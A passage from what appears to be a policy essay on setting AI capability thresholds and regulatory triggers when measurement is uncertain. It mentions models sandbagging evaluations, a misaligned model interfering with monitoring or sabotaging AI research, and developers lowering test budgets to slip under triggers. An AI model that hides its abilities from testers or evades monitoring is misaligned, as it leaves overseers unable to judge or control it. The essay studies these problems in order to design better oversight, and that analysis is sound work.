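| Fully tested model | 8.0 | – | – |
| First release | 9.6 | 20% | 20% |
| Second release | 11.5 | 20% | 44% |
| Third release | 13.8 | 20% | 73% |
| Fourth release | 16.6 | 20% | 107% |
| Fifth release | 19.9 | 20% | 149% |

After five releases, capability has risen to about 2.5 times its starting level (1.2⁵) and the model has passed the 10-hour line, but the rule has never required another full test. This could happen even if the developer isn't trying to avoid one. At METR's rate, if a company released a new model every month, each would be about 21% more capable than the last.

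The obvious fix is to compare each model with the last one that was fully tested. The second release would then need testing, because it is 44% better than the starting model. Under its current policy, Anthropic similarly compares each new public model with those in its latest Risk Report. Anthropic decides how large a gain calls for extra analysis, but the baseline stays the same between reports, so small gains add up.

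A percentage also needs a scale on which 20% has a clear meaning. Gregory Lewis argues in *General capability* (2026) that AI has no such scale. A degree Celsius is the same increase in temperature anywhere on a thermometer, but a small gain on a benchmark may represent a large gain in real ability, or almost none. Lewis thinks benchmarks can usually rank models correctly without showing how far apart they are. Time horizon at least has a natural unit, but a model with a 20% longer horizon isn't necessarily 20% more dangerous. A test with an error of a factor of two also couldn't distinguish a 20% gain from a 30% one.

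### When a model suddenly passes

Some results differ sharply from this gradual rise. AISI's Zero Energy is a simulated network belonging to a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI designed it with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gave it stronger security controls than its earlier simulated networks, and did not deliberately leave a way in. GPT-5.6 Sol never broke into it. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, the next models that AISI reported on, succeeded in every run they completed.

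AISI had expected the range to last. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that experts spent five months building it, and the models solved it on their first attempt. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 completed runs and GPT-6.2 Astra in 12. The newer model's fastest run took a little over five hours and cost about $50. Its twelve successes out of twelve are good evidence that its true success rate in these conditions is above 75%. The conditions were favourable, since nobody was defending the network and a set-up error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended.

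A test with a single pass mark can make steady improvement look like a sudden jump in ability. An example would be a test of a 20-step attack in which the model must complete every step and can try each one up to ten times.

| Chance of success on each try | Chance of completing the whole attack |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.02% |
| 20% | 10% |
| 30% | 56% |
| 50% | 98% |

A model that succeeds on 20% of its tries would usually fail this test, and one that succeeds on 50% would almost always pass. The second rate is 2.5 times the first, the same improvement as in the five small steps. These numbers are invented, and they don't prove that the growth behind AISI's result was gradual. OpenAI may have found a much better training method between Sol and Astra. To tell the two explanations apart, testers would have to look at how far the failed runs got. If Sol usually reached the last few steps, the abruptness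 came from the test, but if it rarely got past the first, the model probably did change a lot.

In the novice trial, completion rates for the core tasks barely differed between the groups. But when Hong and colleagues divided the work into 22 smaller steps, a larger share of the group with AI models reached the step in 21 cases. Such partial progress is uncertain evidence, but it may appear well before anyone completes the whole process.

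Testers should record partial progress as well as passes. The pass mark still matters, though, because an attacker who completes 19 of 20 steps may do little damage, while one who completes all 20 controls the network. Harm can therefore rise suddenly even when skill grows gradually, and a model's complete failure today is weak evidence that its successor will fail too. Active defenders would probably make that rise less sudden, because they might notice an attacker that needed several tries at each step.

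### Tiers or a sliding scale?

If capability rises smoothly, the duties could rise smoothly too. Tiers create a large change at an arbitrary point. Suppose that explaining one named behaviour takes five person-months, and that a developer must explain six behaviours once a model's horizon reaches 10 hours. A developer whose model measures 10.1 hours must do 30 person-months of work, while one whose model measures 9.9 hours does none, although the models are nearly the same.

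This gives the developer a strong reason to stop just below the line. Training a slightly weaker model would do little harm, but the developer might instead test an 11-hour model less thoroughly and get a result of 9.9 hours. Anthropic's experience suggests that developers do face this temptation. Its higher thresholds would have triggered very expensive safeguards or a pause. According to GovAI, one of Anthropic's arguments for the 2026 rewrite was that this gave the company an incentive not to declare that it had reached them.

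A sliding scale would weaken the incentive. For example, a rule could set

behaviours to explain = 1 + 2 × log₂(horizon / 5)

for any model with a horizon of at least 5 hours. That requires one behaviour at 5 hours, three at 10, five at 20 and seven at 40. Lowering the result from 11 hours to 9.9 now saves about 1.5 person-months instead of 30. The incentive doesn't disappear, though. It applies at every level of capability, so every developer gains a little from a low score, and a regulator can't concentrate its checks on models near a line.

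Honest measurement errors also matter less under the sliding scale. If a test measures a horizon of 8 hours for a model whose true horizon is 16, the scale requires the developer to explain about two behaviours instead of the four it should, while the tiered rule requires none. If the scale required developers to explain the most dangerous behaviours first, the developer would at least have explained the two most dangerous ones.

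Some duties can't be divided this way, such as giving outside examiners access to a model or delaying a release. A partial explanation may also be less useful than the share of work completed suggests. If a developer can explain why its model doesn't deceive users but not why it doesn't interfere with monitoring, a misaligned model might still do serious damage in ways the explanation doesn't cover.

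A sliding scale also needs better measurements than tiers do. If Lewis is right that tests mostly rank models, a regulator can still apply a tier by checking whether a model is more capable than some reference model. To use a formula, the regulator needs to know how much more capable it is. The example above treats the step from 5 to 10 hours as equal to the step from 20 to 40, but there is no good evidence that the two add the same amount of danger.

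Clear thresholds also help organisations to act. Anthropic says its old levels made safeguards a condition of release, and that this helped a large and growing company see them as important. An obligation that grows by a few person-months with each model might never become anyone's priority. Anthropic hasn't given up on steps entirely, since its first Frontier Safety Roadmap included a plan to propose a "regulatory ladder" of policies that tighten as risk increases.

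Combining gradual requirements with fixed thresholds would probably work better than using either alone. The number of behaviours a developer must explain, and the effort testers put into elicitation, could rise gradually from a fairly low level of capability. Access for outside examiners and any delay to release would still need fixed thresholds. A developer approaching one of these thresholds would already have explained several behaviours, so crossing it would add less work at once, and the developer would gain less from a result just below it.

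## How should a trigger be set when the measurement is uncertain?

A regulator that uses fixed thresholds has to decide which test result puts a model in the higher tier. If tests usually underestimate a model's time horizon, a trigger of 100 hours would leave many models with true horizons above 100 hours in the lower tier. A lower trigger would catch more of them but also put more harmless models in the higher tier. The best trigger depends on how wrong the test result might be and how harmful each kind of mistake would be.

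### Weighing the two mistakes

Suppose testers put the probability that a model's true capability is above the line at p. Leaving the model in the lower tier has an expected cost of p times the cost of a missed trigger. Moving it up has an expected cost of (1 − p) times the cost of a false alarm. Moving it up is therefore the better choice when

p ≥ cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed trigger)

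If a false trigger and a missed trigger are equally bad, the stricter requirements should apply once the model is more likely than not to be above the capability threshold. If a missed trigger is ten times as bad, a probability of 1/11, or about 9%, is enough.

The higher tier can apply without proof that the model has crossed the threshold. In August, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out Critical capability in Astra. Under a ten-to-one ratio, that would have justified the higher tier unless OpenAI thought the chance that Astra had Critical capability was below 9%.

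### A trigger for the 100-hour tier

In the invented three-tier standard, a developer must give a fuller account of how its model works once the model's time horizon passes 100 hours. To place the trigger, a regulator needs some assumptions about the test and the costs. These are also invented:

- The true horizon is the reading multiplied by an unknown factor. The factor is lognormal, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve. Its median is 1.5 and the standard deviation of its logarithm is 0.5, so there is a 90% chance that the true horizon is between about 0.7 and 3.4 times the reading.
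- A missed trigger costs ten times as much as a false alarm, however far above the line the model is.

The trigger belongs at the reading where the chance of a true horizon above 100 hours is exactly 1/11. On a bell curve, 1/11 of the area lies more than 1.335 standard deviations above the middle, so

trigger = 100 / (1.5 × e^(0.5 × 1.335)) ≈ 34 hours

A model with this reading has a 91% chance of being below the line, so about ten of every eleven such models would be false alarms. This rate follows from treating a missed trigger as ten times worse than a false alarm. Waiting for a reading of 100 hours looks much less sensible, because a model measured at 99 hours already has a 79% chance of being above the line.

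Capability also grows between the test and the decision. METR estimates that horizons double every 3.6 months. At that rate, if the regulator judges the next model on a test that is three months old, the new model's horizon will be about 1.78 times as long as the tested model's (2^(3/3.6)). The trigger then falls to about 19 hours.

The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Trigger with a fresh test (hours) | Trigger with a three-month-old test (hours) |
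|---|---|---|
| As above | 34 | 19 |
| A missed trigger costs 100 times as much as a false alarm | 21 | 12 |
| The two mistakes cost the same | 67 | 37 |
| A false alarm costs ten times as much as a missed trigger | 130 | 73 |
| The median factor is 1 | 51 | 29 |
| The median factor is 3 | 17 | 10 |
| The standard deviation is 0.25 | 48 | 27 |
| The standard deviation is 1 | 18 | 10 |
| Horizons double every 7.2 months | 34 | 26 |

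Raising the cost ratio tenfold, from 10 to 100, only lowers the trigger from 34 hours to 21, a slightly smaller change than doubling the test's uncertainty makes. So people who disagree about how bad a catastrophe would be might still roughly agree on where to set the trigger.

Better testing raises the trigger. Halving the uncertainty moves it from 34 hours to 48, so a developer that tests well could build a more capable model before the top tier applied. This gives developers a useful incentive to improve their tests, as long as the regulator decides how uncertain each test is.

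The median and the spread are the weakest inputs. METR's comparison of scaffolds suggests a median close to 1 for software tasks. AISI's hacking tests gave a sevenfold difference when testers changed only the token budget. Under the assumed distribution, a gap that large would occur about once in a thousand tests, so the distribution is far too optimistic for hacking tests with a small budget.

Regulators could improve these estimates by having developers keep the weights of old models. Testers could then retest last year's models with this year's methods and compare the results with the original ones. The comparison would still miss any ability that neither round of testing brought out.

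The error from sandbagging doesn't follow a bell curve. Suppose that, whatever a model scores, there is a 5% chance it is hiding enough ability to be above 100 hours. The trigger for a fresh test then falls from 34 hours to about 28. If that chance reaches 1 in 11 (about 9%), no score is low enough to keep the model out of the top tier. The developer would need other evidence that the model isn't sandbagging, such as results from careful fine-tuning or a white-box check.

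### How late will testers notice a crossing?

The decision rule takes the quality of the tests as given. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) mathematically models how that quality affects how long testers take to notice that an AI system has crossed a capability threshold.

They measure danger on a single scale and order the tests by the level of danger each can detect. Testing at each level has a sensitivity, which is the rate at which it detects danger there. The testers' estimate is the highest level that any test has detected. An AI system never passes a test for a danger beyond its true level, so the estimate can be too low but never too high. With a constant sensitivity k,

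chance of not having noticed the crossing = e^(−k × distance past the line)

Testers have no chance of noticing at the moment an AI system crosses the capability threshold. Their chance grows as the system moves further past the threshold, and it grows faster if the tests for capability just above it are good.

The main example from Bova and colleagues uses a danger scale from 0 to 10, with the line at 5 and danger rising by one unit each period. They compare two sets of tests, one four times as sensitive as the other. On average, testers notice the crossing half a period late with the more sensitive set and 1.5 periods late with the other. With the less sensitive set, testers also have just under a 10% chance of not noticing before danger reaches the top of the scale. If one unit were a doubling of time horizon, these delays would be about 1.8 and 5.4 months at METR's rate.

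Next they suppose that testing nearly stops above level 6, perhaps because nobody had the resources to write harder tests. The chance of missing the crossing entirely rises to about 10% with the better tests and 40% with the worse ones. If the line is also above level 6, the chance is above 80% for both. If testers instead put all their effort above level 6, they do notice the crossing eventually, but their estimates are far too low until then, so they get little warning. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing resources between tests near the current frontier and tests for more severe dangers.

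A margin makes the trigger easier to test. To notice that a model has passed 100 hours, testers need tasks longer than 100 hours, each of which would take a skilled person more than two working weeks. Tasks near a 34-hour trigger are much easier to write and check. Testers would still need some longer tasks, because a suite that stopped at 34 hours would detect the crossing poorly.

The numbers in the model are illustrative, and Bova and colleagues accept that the sensitivity of real tests will usually be hard to measure. The model's tests never give false alarms, so it can show how late a warning will be but not how cautious a regulator should be. It also implies that enough tests will always reveal the danger, although a bad scaffold or sandbagging could make an AI model fail every test in a suite. Bova and colleagues mention sandbagging as an obstacle but don't model it in detail.

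### Four designs for a trigger

*Policy on the AI Exponential*, which Amodei published in June 2026, proposed a compute filter followed by tests. Models above a compute threshold would have to be tested by a qualified third party in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block a model's deployment if it judged the risks unacceptable. Amodei compares this to how aviation authorities certify aircraft.

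Using a compute threshold to decide which models to test saves testers from examining thousands of weak models, but it can only increase the number of missed triggers, because nobody tests a model that falls below the threshold. Suppose the threshold flags 90% of the models that belong in the higher tier, and the tests would flag 80% of them. If the errors are independent, the two stages together catch only 72% of these models (0.9 × 0.8), compared with 80% if every model were tested.

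A policy can set several triggers and require stricter measures as soon as any one is met. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template policy for developers behind the frontier, works this way. It allows a developer to stay with light measures only while its models score below set levels on general benchmarks, score well below human experts and leading models on cheap tests of dangerous skills, and have no special training on chemical or biological data. METR leaves the cutoff scores blank but advises developers to set them conservatively.

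| Design, with the invented error rates | Missed triggers (share of models that belong in the higher tier) | False alarms (share of the other models) |
|---|---|---|
| Compute filter, then tests | 28% | 5% |
| Whichever trips first | 2% | 55% |

If a missed trigger is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the filter does better than the second design only when fewer than about 16% of models belong in the higher tier. The second design works best when its measures fail for different reasons. Compute and tests complement each other fairly well, because better algorithms can keep a dangerous model below a compute threshold without affecting its test scores. Two benchmarks complement each other less well, since a sandbagging model could deliberately score low on both.

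A trigger can presume that a model belongs in the higher tier unless its developer shows that it belongs in the lower one. Under the stricter measures in METR's template, a developer must show that its models lack each dangerous capability. If it can't rule one out, allowing for a safety margin, it must put the matching safeguards in place or halt development until it can. An internal committee and an outside organisation decide which capabilities the evidence rules out. Before scaling up a leading model, the developer must also argue that the next round of training won't cross a threshold before the safeguards are ready.

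Under this presumption, an ambiguous result can cause a false alarm instead of a missed trigger. The presumption also penalises developers for careless testing. With the test in the worked example, a developer would have to show a reading below 34 hours to stay out of the top tier, and with a test twice as uncertain, below 18 hours. However, the developer produces most of the evidence, so how well the presumption works depends on the people who check that evidence.

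**A fixed margin with scheduled retests.** METR's template calls for a full evaluation whenever effective compute has grown fourfold since the last model evaluated, and at least every six months. A regulator that relies on the latest scheduled test has to set the trigger far enough below the threshold to allow for the growth that could happen before the next test. Under the original assumptions, the trigger for the 100-hour tier would be about 28 hours with monthly tests, 19 hours with quarterly tests, and 11 hours with tests every six months. Because the middle tier starts at 10 hours, the six-month schedule would make almost every model in that tier meet the top tier's requirements.

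In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) suggest a kind of margin that needs no capability test, so developers can't get around it by sandbagging. In one of their four options, companies could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training some time earlier, perhaps nine months. At METR's rate, the newest models would then have time horizons more than five times as long as those of the models doing the research. But later models will be more capable when they reach nine months old, so a model's age can't determine when somebody has to explain it.

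A rebuttable presumption is probably the best of these options for an understanding requirement. Compute or a general benchmark would determine which models it covers, and frequent retests would keep the margin small. This recommendation assumes that developers can meet the higher tier's requirements.

### What the proposals of late 2026 would measure

Amodei's November essay goes further than his June proposal. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that under the November proposal, companies would have to assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using one internally. The government could block training as well as release. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, quotes his proposal to block models that reach certain capability thresholds "without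 corresponding improvements in safety and security".

In September he had also considered limiting the compute that companies use for capabilities research. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, he now prefers capability thresholds administered by a qualified agency, because they reward companies for making models safer and not only for slowing down. That is a good reason, but such thresholds make the law depend on measuring capability. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) criticizes Anthropic for preferring capability evaluations without naming a metric. Anthropic's announcement of the "regulatory ladder" it planned in February also names no measure of risk. A law based on capability or risk would also have to specify how sure the agency must be that a model has crossed a threshold.

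OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, proposes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that developers compare models by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Its logarithm is the average of −log(probability) over the tokens that actually came next, so lower is better. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7.

Pachocki's proposal is also the closest of these to an understanding requirement. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the main passage. Developers would agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and wouldn't cross them until "our ability to understand and monitor AI behavior" reached a concrete milestone. Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning.

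Perplexity has real advantages over compute as a trigger. It registers efficient algorithms, which a compute threshold misses. It is probably also hard to sandbag, because pretraining directly penalises bad predictions. But it has two large weaknesses:

- Companies divide text into tokens differently. Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so its models have lower perplexity per token and would seem closer to any limit, as Davidmanheim points out. Dividing the total by characters of text instead of tokens would remove much of this problem, though companies would still need to use the same text.
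- It measures only pretraining. OpenAI's own figures show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, which Don't Worry About the Vase takes to mean that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later training and reasoning.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated the size of the second problem for models with public weights. Among reasoning models with the same perplexity, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose about half as fast as at the open-weight frontier, with a range of 35% to 75%. Ivanov isn't sure that this applies to the leading companies' models. If it does, the models just under a fixed perplexity limit would become steadily more capable, and the limit would have to be tightened. Perplexity would therefore work better as one of several triggers, any of which could move a model up, than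 as the only one.

Lifland and colleagues would ideally regulate risk itself. Outside assessors would estimate each company's risk, and the government would cap it, for example at a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month, or about 11% over a year. This comes close to applying the decision rule directly, because the assessors would estimate a probability rather than decide whether a model had crossed a threshold. But risk estimates are subjective, and Lifland and colleagues warn that the scheme would be less robust if the government were malicious or incompetent. For earlier stages, they suggest adjusting the rules according to a general capability index that includes some private benchmarks, which are harder to game.

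### If nobody can meet the top tier

All of these calculations assume that a false alarm does fairly little harm. But if no developer can yet explain a model well enough for the top tier, a trigger at 34 hours would ban every model that measures at or above 34 hours. Of the models that measure exactly 34 hours, ten in eleven would be banned even though they are really below 100 hours. Amodei considers stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable. Even so, Parekh reads his November proposals as giving an agency something close to the power to license training.

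Under the decision rule, the trigger rises as the consequences of a false alarm get worse. If keeping a safe model off the market indefinitely is as bad as a missed trigger, the trigger rises to 67 hours. If it is ten times as bad, the trigger rises to 130 hours, which is above the line. A regulator following the rule would then intervene later because the requirement is harder to meet, even though the danger from a dangerous model would be the same.

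This is a strong objection to attaching one very demanding requirement to one cautious trigger, but it doesn't show that a halt would be wrong. Olle Häggström thinks that developers should stop, and *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares the current race to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. If a government agrees with him, it should order a halt openly and give its reasons, because a halt that results from a documentation duty nobody can fulfil is much harder to defend and harder to end.

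The better answer is to divide the top tier into duties and give each its own trigger. With the same test and invented costs, the rule gives:

| Duty | Cost of a missed trigger, relative to a false alarm | Trigger with a fresh test (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Give outside examiners access to the model | 100 | 21 |
| Explain additional named behaviours | 10 | 34 |
| Delay release until the full account is ready | 1 | 67 |

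If a model were measured at 40 hours, outside examiners would study it and its developer would have to explain more of its behaviours, but the developer could still release it. These lighter duties would also produce better evidence about whether the stricter one is needed, since examiners with access may be able to narrow the uncertainty before the model's successors reach 67 hours.

Regulators can also restrict what a partly explained model may do. The most dangerous use may be helping to build its successors. Amodei has proposed a speed limit on this, a law that would make developers wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one. Parekh reports, in the first part of the same commentary, that Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days, whereas Anthropic has voluntarily adopted 14. Häggström finds 14 days hopelessly inadequate.

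The restriction attached to an understanding requirement should end when the developer has produced the required evidence, not on a set date. A developer might be allowed to use the model for AI research only after explaining why the model wouldn't sabotage that research. Pachocki's idea of a concrete milestone is useful because a developer asked for "a fuller account of how the model works" has no clear way to know when it has done enough. Several smaller milestones, each allowing one more kind of use, would make a false alarm less disruptive and so justify an earlier trigger.

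Even a short delay can set a developer back relative to its competitors. Anthropic has postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, which Amodei calls substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. At METR's rate, horizons grow by about 30% in six weeks. A test that typically underestimates horizons by a factor of 1.5 needs a larger correction than that, so a developer could gain more time from one lenient test than it would lose from a six-week delay.

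### Who should measure?

Suppose a developer's model has a measured horizon of 40 hours and the trigger is at 34. To avoid the trigger, the developer needs a result about 15% lower. If the relationship between tokens and horizons in AISI's hacking tests held throughout the range, cutting the token budget by about a fifth would be enough. The developer could present this as an ordinary saving, and an outsider who saw only the final score wouldn't notice.

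Moving the trigger doesn't remove the temptation, because some developer will always be just above it. Bova and colleagues describe a related problem, motivated reasoning, in which a company under a tight deadline dismisses the first warnings as false positives and spends its remaining effort justifying the dismissal, perhaps with new tests designed for that purpose. They also expect competition to draw resources away from testing for the more severe dangers, where sensitivity is most needed.

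These are good reasons to take the final measurement away from the developer. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the AI industry should be allowed to regulate itself at all, and notes that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow. But Amodei's proposals don't leave the decision to companies. In June he suggested that a government agency, or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects, could carry out the tests. In September he also called for outside evaluators to work inside the companies, and in November he made this one of his principles for legislation, modelled on bank supervision.

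METR's recent review of Anthropic suggests some of what such access could provide. Ortutay reports that Anthropic let METR's researchers examine internal data and interview staff. The researchers concluded that the company's progress had sped up and that help from AI was much of the reason, which a benchmark score wouldn't have revealed. But Anthropic had invited METR, and an evaluator that depends on an invitation has some reason to stay on good terms with the company it reviews.

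Outside evaluators can also have reasons to understate a model's capability. If developers choose and pay their evaluators, lenient ones will attract more business. A government agency might hesitate to halt a leading national company during a race with China, or might overstate a model's capability to punish a company that has annoyed the administration. Amodei therefore wants protections against favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

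A regulator could reduce these problems by assigning evaluators itself and paying them from a levy on all developers. The developer would probably still have to help run the tests, since it knows best how to get good performance from its model. But the evaluator should choose the tasks, set the token budget and keep some tasks private. It should also be able to compare the result with how the developer uses the model in its own work.

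The evaluator could report the probability that a model is above the line, while the law would fix in advance how heavily to weigh a missed trigger against a false one. This separates the measurement from the decision about what risks are acceptable. It also lets the regulator check the evaluator's record. If the evaluator gave a hundred models a 5% chance each of being above the line, and retests a year later put 30 of them above it, the regulator would know that the estimates were too low and could withdraw the evaluator's licence.
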